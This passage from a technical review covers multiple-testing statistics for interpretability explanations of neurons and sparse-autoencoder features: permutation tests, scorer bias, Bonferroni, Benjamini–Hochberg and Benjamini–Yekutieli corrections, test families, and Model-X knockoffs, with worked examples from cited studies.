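The p-value is again (1 + b)/(1 + B). For one class chosen in advance, an AUC of about 0.57 is significant at the 5% level in a one-sided test. For the best of 1,000 classes, the threshold rises to about 0.66. If the method also searches combinations of concepts, each shuffle has to repeat that search, which can be slow.

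Rare concepts dominate this maximum because their AUCs vary most by chance. To treat concepts more equally, a researcher can divide each AUC's distance from 0.5 by its standard error before taking the maximum.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, took the maximum over features instead of concepts. They compared activations on a model's answers to introspective questions, such as what fascinates it, with activations on recipes and car-repair instructions. They then shuffled the answers between the groups 200 times, recording the largest difference for any feature each time. With 200 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/201, or about 0.005.

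They shuffled individual answers, although up to 100 answers came from the same prompt. Answers to the same prompt tend to be similar, so the shuffled maximum is probably too small, and shuffling whole prompts would be safer. The null hypothesis is also weak, since hardly anyone would expect a model to have identical activations on philosophical writing and recipes.

Testing only the winning concept on held-out data makes the maximum unnecessary. Dalal and colleagues set aside 20% of their downloaded pictures for this test, and *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) selects features on one part of its data and judges them on another. Madras and colleagues use half of their queries to find candidate behaviours and the other half to test them. An advantage of the maximum method is that it uses all the data for both the search and the test.

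### Systematic errors by the scorer

A scorer that keeps making the same kind of mistake can also produce small p-values. Suppose a feature activates mostly on letters, and the scorer tends to approve letters whatever the explanation is. It might then be right 55% of the time with a worthless explanation. If it gets 550 of 1,000 passages right, the p-value against coin-toss guessing is about 0.001. At the same accuracy on 10,000 passages, the p-value would be practically zero.

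*Abandon Statistical Significance* (2017) points out that the usual null hypothesis assumes zero systematic error as well as zero effect. Rejecting it may therefore show only that the measurement is biased. Testing on new passages does not help, because the scorer will make the same mistakes on them. If the null were instead a minimum standard of 0.7, a bias this small would not be enough on its own to reject it. *A Proposed Hybrid Effect Size Plus p-Value Criterion* (2021) also gives small biases in the set-up as a reason to test for effects large enough to matter.

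A more direct remedy is to have the same scorer judge the same passages using a wrong explanation, then test the difference in accuracy. If the choice of explanation has no effect, swapping the scorer's two answers for a passage should not matter. The researcher can therefore swap the answers at random for about half the passages, recalculate the difference, and repeat this many times. The p-value is the share of repeats in which the difference is at least as large as the original one. The wrong explanation should be plausible, such as "polite phrases in letters".

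### Testing neurons against other neurons

*In Search of Grandmother Cells* (Knauer and Rodner, 2026) uses a different null hypothesis, that a neuron is no more closely tied to a concept than other neurons are. A grandmother cell is a neuron that responds to only one concept. Knauer and Rodner looked for such neurons in TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. They gave it records from a hospital emergency department and used diagnosis codes as the concepts.

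For each neuron and diagnosis, they calculated the mutual information, which measures how much a neuron's activation reveals about whether a patient has the diagnosis. They then defined two measures:

surprisal = −log(share of neurons with at least as much mutual information with this diagnosis)

selectivity = surprisal for this diagnosis / sum of the neuron's surprisals for all diagnoses

The p-value for surprisal is the share of neurons that appears inside the logarithm. The p-value for selectivity is (1 − selectivity)^(C−1), where C is the number of diagnoses. To allow for the search, Knauer and Rodner multiply the smaller of the two p-values by 2NC, where N is the number of neurons. The factor 2NC counts two tests for every pair of neuron and diagnosis.

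For each of four prediction tasks, they report the pair with the best combination of surprisal and selectivity:

| Prediction task | Diagnosis | Surprisal | Selectivity | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer to intensive care | Congenital malformations | 6.13 | 0.73 | 0.000002 |
| Hospitalisation | Transport accidents | 5.80 | 0.62 | 0.006 |
| Death in hospital | Transport accidents | 5.80 | 0.53 | 0.89 |
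| Critical outcome | Transport accidents | 7.74 | 0.30 | 1.00 |

The neuron in the last row has the highest surprisal possible with 2,304 neurons, yet its p-value is 1. A neuron always counts itself in the share, so the smallest possible p-value for surprisal is 1/N. Multiplying by 2NC turns this into 2C, which is always above 1, so only selectivity can make a result significant. Knauer and Rodner acknowledge that selectivity effectively decides significance. Even in a random network, some neuron ranks first for each diagnosis, so ranking first is not evidence of an association.

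The calculation of p-values for selectivity treats mutual information as independent across neurons and surprisal as independent across diagnoses. These are strong assumptions, because neurons in a network process related information and the diagnoses form a hierarchy of broad and narrow categories. Knauer and Rodner list both problems as limitations, and note that their formulas hold only approximately for a finite number of neurons.

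Phipson and Smyth discuss the same difficulty in genetics and recommend shuffling samples instead of genes, because genes are not independent. Here, the equivalent would be shuffling the diagnoses among patients, keeping each patient's set of diagnoses together, and repeating the whole search. That would preserve the relationships between neurons and between diagnoses. Trustworthy p-values would not change the highest selectivity, which was 0.73, so none of these neurons came close to responding to a single concept.

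### Error margins and sets of concepts

A p-value does not show whether another explanation would have done just as well. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025) address this in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* with two methods, which they test on image classifiers.

They first calculate an error margin that holds for every candidate concept at once. For accuracy measured on n independent images, with probability at least 1 − δ, no measured score is further from its true value than

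r = √[log(2|C| / δ) / (2n)]

where |C| is the number of candidate concepts. With 10,000 images and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.014 for one concept and 0.023 for 1,000. Searching more concepts widens it only slowly, because |C| is inside a logarithm. The true score of the chosen concept is then within 2r of the best true score among the candidates, though the best candidate may still be a poor description.

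The margin for AUC is much larger when a concept is rare, because the denominator becomes 2ρ(1 − ρ)n, where ρ is the share of images that show the concept. For INVERT's 1,000 classes, each with 50 of the 50,000 images, the margin is 0.33, so a measured AUC of 0.96 guarantees only that the true AUC is at least 0.63. In simulations by Yan and colleagues, accuracy converged fastest to its true value, but when a concept is rare, an overly broad explanation hardly changes accuracy.

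Their other method gives a set of concepts instead of the single best one. It draws 100 new datasets from the original images with replacement, labels the neuron again on each one, and counts how often each concept comes out best. It then adds concepts to the set, starting with the most frequent, until the set accounts for at least 95 of the 100 runs. The runs can share the same computed activations, so in one test all 100 added only about 30% to the running time.

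Yan and colleagues applied this to Network Dissection, which compares a neuron's activations with outlines of objects, and to CLIP-Dissect, which matches neurons with words using a model trained on images and text. The table gives the average share of runs that returned the most frequent concept, then the average number of concepts needed to cover 90% of runs.

| Labelling method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt |
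|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect | 67% / 3.1 | 51% / 5.9 | 54% / 5.6 |
| Network Dissection | 79% / 2.1 | 91% / 1.3 | 28% / 7.0 |

For many neurons, then, a different sample of images would have produced a different label. Some of these labels may be near-synonyms of the original, which matters less than a change to an unrelated concept.

Yan and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the probability that the set contains the correct concept. The bound depends on how often a single run picks the wrong concept and on how many runs the set covers. It assumes that the correct concept is among the candidates and that its true score exceeds every other candidate's by a fixed margin. The first assumption would have been false for the "African chameleon" neuron, because "Chinese text" was not a candidate until Bykov and colleagues added it.

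The proof also treats the 100 runs as independent trials, although they all reuse the same images. If those images favour the wrong concept, most of the runs will too, so the set may be wrong even if it is small and stable.

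## Correcting for thousands of tests with Bonferroni and Benjamini–Hochberg

Once each explanation has a p-value, a researcher has to decide how small it must be for the explanation to pass. The Bonferroni and Benjamini–Hochberg (BH) rules both set a threshold that depends on m, the number of tests. Bonferroni limits the FWER, and BH limits the FDR.

With Bonferroni, a researcher accepts every explanation whose p-value is at most α/m. Each false explanation then has at most an α/m chance of passing, and there are at most m of them, so the chance that any of them passes is at most α. This holds no matter how the tests are related.

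BH takes three steps, where q is the chosen FDR level:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the kth smallest p-value with kq/m.
3. Find the largest k for which the p-value is at or below its threshold, and accept the explanations with the k smallest p-values.

The table applies both rules to ten explanations at a level of 0.05. The Bonferroni threshold is 0.005 for all of them.

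| Rank | p-value | BH threshold | Passes Bonferroni | Passes BH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | yes | yes |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.010 | yes | yes |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.015 | no | yes |
| 4 | 0.021 | 0.020 | no | yes |
| 5 | 0.023 | 0.025 | no | yes |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.030 | no | no |
| 7 | 0.090 | 0.035 | no | no |
| 8 | 0.280 | 0.040 | no | no |
| 9 | 0.550 | 0.045 | no | no |
| 10 | 0.830 | 0.050 | no | no |

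Without a correction, six explanations would pass. The fourth passes BH even though its p-value is above its own threshold, because the fifth p-value is below its threshold and BH accepts every explanation up to that rank.

BH is based on an estimate of the share of passing explanations that are false. If every explanation with a p-value of at most t passes, at most mt false ones pass on average. Dividing mt by the total number that pass gives a cautious estimate. With t = 0.023 the estimate is 0.23/5, or 4.6%, and with t = 0.041 it is 0.41/6, or 6.8%. Benjamini and Hochberg show that their rule produces the longest list of passing explanations for which this estimate is no higher than q.

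The estimate is cautious because it treats all m explanations as false. As Wang and Ramdas (2021) note in *False discovery rate control with e-values*, if the p-values of the false explanations are independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1, the FDR is exactly q times the share of tested explanations that are false. If 8,000 of a catalogue's 10,000 explanations are false, BH at q = 0.1 therefore gives an FDR of 0.08.

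### Ten thousand features

Suppose a researcher runs a permutation test on 10,000 features, with ten activating and ten non-activating passages for each. A perfect score has a p-value of 1/184,756, or about 0.0000054. The Bonferroni threshold is 0.05/10,000, or 0.000005, so no feature can pass, even with a perfect score.

Under BH at 0.1, the threshold for the smallest p-value is 0.00001, so one perfect score is enough. The looser level matters because Bonferroni and BH have the same threshold for the smallest p-value at the same level, as *Statistical analysis of high-dimensional biomedical data* points out. BH at 0.05 would require two perfect scores.

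With five passages in each group, a perfect score has a p-value of 1/252, so about 40 of 10,000 worthless explanations would get one by luck. For luck to account for only a tenth of the features that pass, the list must be about ten times that long, so a perfect score passes BH at 0.1 only if at least 397 features pass. If 300 features had perfect scores and the rest did much worse, none would pass, although about 260 of the 300 perfect scores would probably not be due to luck.

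| Passages in each group | p-value of a perfect score | Perfect scores by luck among 10,000 | Shortest list that can pass BH at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0040 | 40 | 397 |
| 6 | 0.0011 | 11 | 109 |
| 7 | 0.00029 | 3 | 30 |
| 8 | 0.000078 | 0.8 | 8 |
| 10 | 0.0000054 | 0.05 | 1 |

A few more passages per feature therefore make a large difference when the sets are this small. Real explanations are rarely perfect, so they need more passages than a perfect one would. The next table gives the approximate number of passages that an explanation with a true detection accuracy of 75% needs for an 80% chance of passing. The BH row assumes that 2,000 of the 10,000 explanations pass, which makes the threshold 0.02.

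| Threshold | Null hypothesis: guessing | Null hypothesis: accuracy of at most 70% |
|---|---|---|
| One test at 0.05 | 23 | 500 |
| BH at 0.1 | 31 | 680 |
| Bonferroni at 0.05 | 106 | 2,280 |

When many explanations are true, BH requires only about a third more passages than a single test, while Bonferroni requires more than four times as many. The choice of null hypothesis matters more than the choice of correction. If the null hypothesis is guessing, even a list of vague explanations can have a low FDR, because nearly all of them do better than guessing.

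Scoring 680 passages for each of 10,000 features would cost about $400 at the price Paulo and colleagues estimated for detection. For rare features, the main constraint is finding enough activating passages. A researcher can reduce m by dropping features with too few passages before testing. This doesn't bias the result if the decision to drop a feature depends only on its number of passages and not on its scores.

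### Features that share errors

The original proof for BH requires the p-values of the false explanations to be independent. Benjamini and Yekutieli (2001), in *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing under Dependency*, proved that BH also controls the false discovery rate under a kind of positive dependence. Roughly, when the p-value of one false explanation is higher, the other p-values must tend to be higher too. One-sided tests on positively correlated, normally distributed measurements meet this condition.

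Scores for features in the same SAE share errors for several reasons. Researchers often score the features on the same passages, so an unrepresentative sample can raise or lower many scores at once. They also use the same scorer, which may make the same mistake on a passage for dozens of explanations. And an SAE may contain near-copies of a feature or split one concept among several features, such as one for "sorry", another for "we regret" and a third for apologies in general. Shared errors probably explain why average simulation scores in the ETH Zürich study changed so much between draws of passages.

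Most of this dependence is probably positive, but some SAEs allow only a fixed number of features to be active at once, so activating one can displace another. Benjamini and Yekutieli's condition is hard to verify for a real catalogue, and Carlson (2025), in *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data*, considers the dependence between SAE features too complicated to assume that the condition holds.

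The Benjamini–Yekutieli correction works under any dependence. It runs BH at a lower level:

q / (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m)

The denominator is 2.9 for ten tests and about 9.8 for 10,000. In the earlier table of ten p-values, only the smallest would pass, one fewer than under Bonferroni. With 10,000 features and q = 0.1, a perfect ten-against-ten score would pass only in a list of at least six, and a perfect five-against-five score only in a list of at least 3,884.

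Without the correction, and with no assumption about dependence, BH at 0.1 guarantees only that the FDR for 10,000 tests is below 0.98. No smaller correction factor works in general, but ordinary dependence between features is probably much milder than the worst case it covers. Wang and Ramdas's version of BH for e-values, another measure of evidence, doesn't need the factor.

Dependence can also make results misleading when BH is working correctly. Kanduri, Mamica and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of counter-intuitive levels of false discoveries in datasets with strong intra-correlations*, simulated 10,000 datasets with no real effects, each with 10,000 features, many of them strongly correlated. BH at 0.05 produced no findings in more than 95% of the datasets, as it should, but in the others up to 20% of all the features were sometimes false findings. In real measurements of about 65 metabolites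 with shuffled labels, up to 85% of the features sometimes passed.

The lecture notes *Testing Multiple Hypotheses* describe the limiting case of dependence, where all m tests are copies of one test. If the null hypothesis is true, either every test passes or none does. They all pass with probability q, so the FDR is exactly q, but whenever the tests produce findings, all m are false.

A long list of accepted claims is therefore weak evidence that some of them are true. In a comparison by Kanduri and colleagues, Bonferroni led to few false positives but had low power, BH had high power but sometimes led to many false positives, and Benjamini–Yekutieli fell in between. If all the features are tested on the same passages, a researcher can measure this risk by shuffling whole passages, which keeps the features correlated, then rerunning BH and counting the false positives from each shuffle.

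### Which tests to count

The value of m depends on which tests belong together, a set statisticians call a family. Suppose a researcher tests the features in each of 20 layers, runs BH at 0.1 on each layer separately, and reports the layer with the most findings. If every explanation is worthless and the layers are independent, there is an 88% chance that at least one layer has findings, all of them false. If the researcher puts all 20 layers in one family, the chance of any finding is 10%.

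The same problem arises with SAE widths, explainer prompts and the threshold for calling a feature active. Trying three widths, four prompts and five thresholds produces 60 versions of the analysis. Abandoned versions count too if the researcher would have reported them had they worked. Multiplying every p-value by 60 before running BH is safe if BH is valid for each version, but too strict when the versions give similar results. Choosing the version on one part of the data and testing it on another is less wasteful.

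Adding tests to a family always lowers the Bonferroni threshold, but the effect on the BH threshold depends on which tests are added. If 20 layers have the same proportion of true explanations, pooling them barely changes the BH threshold, because the number of tests and the number of accepted explanations both grow about twentyfold. The threshold becomes stricter if the added layer contains only worthless explanations, and looser for all the other explanations if thousands of easy ones, such as "the word 'Stark'", are added.

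Benjamini and Hochberg's example, a trial of two treatments in 421 heart attack patients, shows how much the grouping of tests into families can matter. They divided its 40 hypotheses into four families, one of which contained 15 comparisons of deaths, bleeding and other events after treatment. The p-value for lower mortality was 0.0095, the fourth smallest of the 15. It failed the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0033 but passed the BH threshold of 0.013. In a single family of 40, it would have passed BH only if at least seven other results had also passed.

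*Beyond Job Titles* (2026), which uses SAE features to compare job advertisements, also keeps its tests in separate families. One has 110 hypotheses, another 176 about business analysts, and a third 246 about software engineers. The largest has 1,867 tests, 1,271 of which check earlier definitions. The paper does not recompute the corrections across all its experiments, so each error rate applies to one family, not to the whole project. But it reports the number of tests in each family and does not count results from reused advertisements as independent replications.

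A reasonable rule is that claims belong in one family if readers will treat them as one list, or if the researcher could have chosen to report any of them as the main result. Researchers should define the family before they see the p-values, because afterwards they can easily limit it to the best results.

### Picking from the accepted list

The FDR guarantee applies to the accepted list as a whole. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 explanations pass, and 100 of those 1,000 (10%) are false. Of the accepted explanations, 850 name a single word, and 10 of those are false. The other 150 describe abstract ideas such as deception, and 90 of those are false. A researcher who writes a paper about the abstract features is relying on a set of explanations of which 60% are false.

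Running BH at 0.1 again on the 150 would not help, because the researcher chose them after they had passed. Wang and Ramdas describe a correction for a set of s tests chosen after seeing the results, which lowers the level to qs/m. With p-values, this correction works only under certain conditions on how the p-values depend on each other and how the researcher selected the tests. Otherwise it also requires the Benjamini–Yekutieli factor.

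In the example, the new level is 0.1 × 150/10,000, or 0.0015. If 40 of the 150 pass at that level, the p-value threshold is 0.0004, compared with 0.01 for the original list of 1,000. The many easy single-word explanations that passed no longer loosen the threshold for the abstract ones.

Separating the two groups before testing is better. An explanation's text exists before its final score, so a researcher can sort all 10,000 explanations into those about single words and those about abstract ideas, then run BH on each group separately. The abstract group must include the explanations that fail as well as those that pass.

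### Hypotheses about text

Some researchers use SAEs to study collections of text rather than the model. They look for features related to an outcome, such as clicks on a headline, and treat the features' explanations as hypotheses about what drives the outcome. Because an SAE supplies thousands of candidate features, the choice of correction strongly affects what they find.

*Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng et al., 2025) introduces a method called HypotheSAEs. The method trains an SAE with about 1,000 features on text embeddings, then picks the 20 features that best predict the outcome, using a regression that sets most coefficients to zero. GPT-4o writes three explanations of each feature, and the one that best matches the feature becomes a hypothesis. GPT-4o-mini then reads held-out texts and marks which ones fit each hypothesis. A final regression on these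 marks tests all 20 hypotheses together, with a Bonferroni threshold of 0.05/20, or 0.0025.

The correction covers 20 tests instead of 1,000 because the hypotheses were selected and tested on different texts. Across three datasets (headlines, restaurant reviews and speeches in the US Congress), 45 of the 60 hypotheses passed. Three earlier methods each produced between 20 and 24 hypotheses that passed. With Bonferroni at 0.05, the expected total number of false positives across the three datasets is at most 0.15, so nearly all 45 associations are probably real if the regressions' assumptions hold.

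Movva and colleagues also explain why a predictive feature should lead to a predictive hypothesis. Let S be the difference in the average outcome between texts with and without some property, with outcomes between 0 and 1. Then

|S(explanation) − S(feature)| ≤ (1 − min(precision, recall)) / min(u, v)

where u is the share of texts that do not fit the explanation and v is the share on which the feature is inactive. With precision and recall of 0.9 and u and v of 0.95, the right side is about 0.105. A feature with a difference of 0.15 then guarantees a difference of only 0.045 for its explanation. Many of the differences for headlines were about that size, so the held-out test is much stronger evidence than the inequality.

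A hypothesis can pass the test without being important or distinct from the others. One hypothesis about economic growth passed even though speeches on that topic were only one percentage point more likely to come from Republicans. Six of the 15 successful hypotheses about restaurants concerned bad service or rude staff. When Movva and colleagues generated 100 hypotheses about Congress instead of 20, 33 passed, so most of the extra ones failed.

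Multiple-testing corrections also cannot remove confounding. The phrase "I ask unanimous consent" strongly predicted Republican speech, probably because Republicans held the majority at the time and managed much of the Senate's routine business. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) lets researchers account for known factors like this when they select features.

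Carlson takes the opposite approach, testing every feature first and explaining only those that pass. The SAE comes from an existing language model, so its set of features does not depend on the texts under study. A feature counts as present in a text if it activates on any token. The null hypothesis is that the feature is equally common in the treatment and control groups of an experiment.

Carlson controls the k-FWER, the probability of accepting k or more false claims, and mostly uses k = 5 and a limit of 5%. The threshold comes from simulated data that preserve the correlations between features:

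1. Subtract each feature's average from its measurements.
2. Multiply all of a person's measurements by one random number from a standard normal distribution, and add up the results for each feature.
3. Record the kth largest total, and repeat many times.

The first threshold is the 95th percentile of the recorded values. If at least k features pass it, further rounds can lower the threshold and accept more features. With k = 1, this procedure controls the ordinary FWER.

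Carlson reanalysed four experiments. The treatments were reading an expert's explanation of inflation, reading a news article about inflation, seeing evidence that someone had read an article before opposing cuts to police funding, and having access to ChatGPT while writing an email.

| Treatment | Texts | Features tested | Accepted, FWER | Accepted, 5-FWER | Four false claims as a share of the longer list |
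|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert explanation | 758 | 5,420 | 106 | 162 | 2% |
| News article | 673 | 5,548 | 3 | 17 | 24% |
| Evidence of reading | 879 | 4,697 | 5 | 15 | 27% |
| ChatGPT | 138 | 5,435 | 46 | 128 | 3% |

Plain Bonferroni accepted 97 features in the first experiment and three in the second, on news, so allowing for correlations made little difference by itself. Relaxing the criterion made a much bigger difference. The three news features were uninformative; one was "a" or "an" before "result". The list of 17 included supply and demand, which the original study had also found, and labour shortages, which it had not.

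The last column of the table shows that the same criterion can be strict for a long list and lenient for a short one. Carlson also describes controlling the false discovery exceedance, which limits the probability that the FDP is above a chosen value. If that value is 10%, a researcher could add 13 features to the list of 162 but would have to discard the entire list of 17.

These error rates apply to the claim that feature 1174 became more common, but not to the written explanation that it represents words like "consumer" and "demand". Carlson checks each explanation by detection on held-out texts and calls it well interpreted if its accuracy is above 0.75, the median score in Paulo and colleagues' test. But half of their test passages activated the feature, while Carlson's held-out texts are an ordinary sample. If a feature is present in 5% of such texts, a scorer that always answers "no"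 is right 95% of the time. The 0.75 standard is therefore very weak for rare features, and balanced accuracy would be a better measure. In HypotheSAEs, the error rates do cover the explanations, because the final test uses the wording of the hypothesis instead of the feature.

Carlson argues that the method leaves researchers few choices and that they can register the remaining ones in advance. But the four analyses were not preregistered, and researchers could still vary the SAE, the layer, k and the size of the held-out sample. Carlson recommends checking k by randomly assigning people to fake treatment groups, so that every finding is false, and seeing whether too many features pass.

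### Cheap leads

Some work with SAEs generates hypotheses without controlling any error rate. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares two sets of documents by selecting up to 200 features with the largest differences in frequency, all above three percentage points. A language model turns these features into hypotheses and gives each a confidence between 0 and 1. With 500 documents in each set, a feature whose true frequency is 20% in both has about a 12% chance of appearing at least three points more common in the first. With 50,000 documents in each, the chance is practically zero. A fixed threshold can therefore exclude trivial effects, but the number of false leads that pass it depends on the sample size.

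In *Position* (2025), Peng, Movva and colleagues argue that SAEs are most useful for discovering concepts that nobody thought to look for, even if other methods are better at acting on known ones. Once an SAE has suggested a concept, researchers can label the data for it and test it without relying on the feature. On this view, a false explanation wastes little more than the effort of the follow-up test that exposes it, while an overly strict correction may make researchers miss the discovery, as it did with labour shortages.

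This is a good argument for a lenient first stage when the follow-up test takes little effort and someone actually runs it. A researcher with time to check 20 features might reasonably prefer a list that is half false to one with only three entries. The second stage can then be strict without requiring many passages. If the researcher tests those 20 explanations on new passages with a Bonferroni threshold of 0.0025, a perfect score on six activating and six non-activating passages is enough. An explanation with 75% accuracy needs about 50 passages to have an 80% chance of rejecting the null hypothesis of guessing, compared with 106 when the correction covers all 10,000 explanations.

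The argument is weaker for a public catalogue, whose users may never run the second stage. Its publishers could report the p-value of every explanation they tested, including those that failed, along with the null hypothesis and the number of tests. Users could then choose their own thresholds, such as a loose one to find 50 leads or a strict one if they planned to rely on a single explanation. A user who had chosen feature 4217 without looking at any scores would not need to correct for the other 9,999 features.

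## Selecting features with knockoffs

Carlson's method tests each feature separately by comparing how often it appears in two groups of texts. This detects marginal association, a relationship between a feature and a label measured without accounting for other features. If the label records whether a company's email answers a complaint, feature 4217 will probably pass the test. Separate features for "sorry" and "we regret" will pass too, and a feature for formal greetings may pass only because formal emails contain more apologies.

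Researchers use knockoffs to test a narrower claim, that a feature helps predict the label even when the activations of all the other features are known. This is called a conditional association. If Xⱼ is the activation of feature j and Y is the label, the null hypothesis is that Y is independent of Xⱼ given all the other features. For example, the greetings feature is null if it doesn't help predict complaints once the activations of the apology features are known. Candès, Fan and colleagues (2016) introduced the version described here, Model-X knockoffs, in *Panning for Gold* and applied it to a genetic study of Crohn's disease.

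A marginal test can also miss features that matter. Suppose two features are each independently active on a random half of the passages, and the label is "yes" when exactly one is active. Neither feature alone is related to the label, but together they determine it.

Geneticists often defend marginal tests by arguing that a variant correlated with an important one is still a useful lead. Candès and colleagues accept this, but point out that the finding then concerns a region of the genome, while the FDR still counts single variants. Similarly, the greetings feature may lead a researcher to the apology features, but a list full of such leads has no clear error rate.

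As with Carlson's error rates, neither kind of test covers the written explanations, which Lamsiyah and colleagues treat as separate hypotheses. A list of features with an FDR of 10% may therefore have a much larger share of wrong explanations.

### Building the copies

Researchers could in principle calculate a p-value for each conditional null hypothesis and then apply BH, but the usual p-values are unreliable when there are many features. Candès and colleagues simulated logistic regressions with 500 observations and 200 features. A useless feature had a p-value of 0.05 or less in 17–19% of the simulations, and 0.001 or less in about 2%. They also describe a test that gives valid p-values by repeatedly replacing one feature with random values drawn from its distribution given the others, but it requires refitting the model too many times to be practical for thousands of features.

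Knockoffs avoid p-values. For every feature, the researcher generates a synthetic copy, X̃ⱼ, and the copies must have two properties:

- *Exchangeability*: swapping any set of features with their knockoffs leaves the joint distribution of all the features and knockoffs unchanged.
- *No further information*: given the real features, the knockoffs are independent of the label. This holds automatically if the researcher generates them without using the labels.

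Shuffling a feature's activations among the passages would not produce a valid knockoff. The real greetings feature is correlated with apologies, so it predicts complaints to some extent, but a shuffled copy would not. The real feature would therefore look more predictive than its copy even though it is null. *Robust inference with knockoffs* (Barber, Candès and Samworth, 2018) explains that the copy of a null feature must keep that feature's correlation with the informative ones to be a fair control.

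If the features follow a multivariate normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean 0 and covariance matrix Σ, a simple formula produces valid knockoffs:

X̃ = X − sΣ⁻¹X + U

Here U is random normal noise with covariance 2sI − s²Σ⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix. When every feature has a variance of 1, the correlation between a feature and its own knockoff is 1 − s, and its correlation with another feature's knockoff equals its correlation with that other feature. A larger s makes it easier to tell a feature from its knockoff, but s cannot exceed twice the smallest eigenvalue of Σ, which is close to zero when some feature is nearly a linear combination of others.

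### From copies to a list

The researcher next fits one model that predicts the label from all the features and all the knockoffs. A common choice is a regression that penalises large coefficients and sets many of them to zero. If βⱼ is the coefficient of feature j and β̃ⱼ that of its knockoff, then

Wⱼ = |βⱼ| − |β̃ⱼ|

A large positive W is evidence that the feature carries information its copy lacks.

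For a null feature j, Wⱼ is equally likely to be positive or negative. Because features and knockoffs are exchangeable, swapping the feature's activations with those of its knockoff leaves their joint distribution unchanged. The swap also leaves their relationship to the label unchanged, because a null feature adds nothing to the information the other features give about the label. Since the swap turns Wⱼ into −Wⱼ, the two values must be equally likely. The same argument works for any set of null features at once, so their signs are independent of one another, however strongly the features are correlated.

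The negative values therefore show how many null features to expect among the positive ones. If 11 features have a W of −0.158 or lower, we should expect about 11 null features, or fewer, with a W of 0.158 or higher. The knockoff+ rule selects every feature with W ≥ τ, where τ is the smallest threshold t that satisfies

(1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number of features with W ≥ t) ≤ q

Candès and colleagues prove that this keeps the FDR at or below q for any sample size and any relationship between features and label, provided the knockoffs are valid.

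Because of the added 1, the rule selects either no features or at least ten at q = 0.1, and either none or at least 20 at q = 0.05. This may partly explain why Gaussian knockoffs selected none of 89 candidates from GPT-2 in Khera's comparison in *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*.

### An experiment on film reviews

In November 2025, Enkhbayar applied this method to features from an SAE at layer 3 of Pythia-70M. The SAE had 32,768 features, and the data were 4,096 film-review sentences that people had labelled positive or negative. Estimating a covariance matrix requires more sentences than features, so Enkhbayar kept only the 512 features with the highest average activation. This choice did not use the labels, so it does not bias the test.

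Enkhbayar generated Gaussian knockoffs for the 512 features and fitted a penalised logistic regression to all 1,024 columns. The values of W ranged from −0.445 to 1.553, and 332 were positive. At a target FDR of 0.1, the threshold was 0.158, and 129 features passed.

We can work out how many features had strongly negative values. If N features had a W of −0.158 or lower, the rule requires

(1 + N) / 129 ≤ 0.1

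so 1 + N can be at most 12.9, and N at most 11. In fact N should be exactly 11 unless some values tie. With fewer, the rule could have lowered the threshold further, either adding a feature to the list or allowing one more negative value. The estimated share of false selections is then 12/129, or 9.3%.

Enkhbayar concludes from these results that about 25% of the features carry information about sentiment and that the other 75% are noise or spurious correlations. The paper also states that researchers can report that at most 10% of the 129 discoveries are false. Even perfect knockoffs would not guarantee this, because the FDP of a single list can be higher than the FDR. Knockoffs are also partly random, and Enkhbayar used only one random seed. Another seed would have given different copies and perhaps a different list.

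### Are the knockoffs valid?

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which Gaussian knockoffs violate here because SAE activations are not Gaussian. The activations are never negative, and most are zero on most text. One of Enkhbayar's highest-ranked features was active on only 5% of the sentences. A Gaussian knockoff of that feature has the right average and roughly the right correlations, but it is almost never exactly zero and is often negative. The feature and its knockoff are therefore easy to tell apart, and swapping them changes the joint distribution. Enkhbayar acknowledges the Gaussian approximation in the abstract but says elsewhere in the paper that the method does not assume normality.

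Gaussian knockoffs can produce false selections. Suppose the label depends only on whether feature A is active, not on how strongly. Feature B is active on the same sentences as A, but its strength varies independently. Once we know A, B tells us nothing more about the label, so B is null. But a regression that uses the strength of A will fit the label imperfectly, and adding B will improve the fit. A valid knockoff of B would be active on the same sentences and would improve the fit just as much. A Gaussian knockoff copies only the linear correlation between A and B, so it tends to help less, and B gets a positive W more than half the time.

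*Deep Knockoffs* (2018) states that control of the FDR depends entirely on knowing the features' distribution exactly. Barber and colleagues later relaxed this requirement by proving that the FDR rises only in proportion to the error in estimating each feature's distribution given the others. They also cite examples in which matching only averages and covariances fails to control the FDR because the features have heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution. Features that are usually zero and occasionally large may have the same problem.

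Fan, Gao and colleagues (2025) give the best defence of Enkhbayar's approach in *Asymptotic FDR Control with Model-X Knockoffs*. They prove that, under certain conditions, Gaussian knockoffs control the FDR in large samples even when the features are not Gaussian, provided W depends only on averages and covariances. In data on HIV mutations, which are categorical and therefore far from normal, the FDR was close to its target of 0.2 in almost all cases. But the coefficients of a penalised logistic regression depend on more than averages and covariances. Fan and colleagues conjecture that, for such statistics, the knockoffs must match further aspects of the distribution.

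Enkhbayar also had to estimate the covariance matrix, which has 131,328 distinct entries for 512 features, from the same 4,096 sentences that the test used. Generating knockoffs requires no labels, so a researcher could fairly easily reduce this weakness by running Pythia on millions of unlabelled sentences to estimate the features' distribution. *Deep Knockoffs* trains a neural network to generate the copies, and such a network could also reproduce the many zeros better than a Gaussian formula.

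A researcher could also check the FDR directly by keeping the real activations, generating artificial labels from 50 known features, running the whole procedure, and counting how many of the selected features are not among the 50. Repeating this with different features and different kinds of labels would show how far the actual FDR is from 0.1.

### Accuracy and separation

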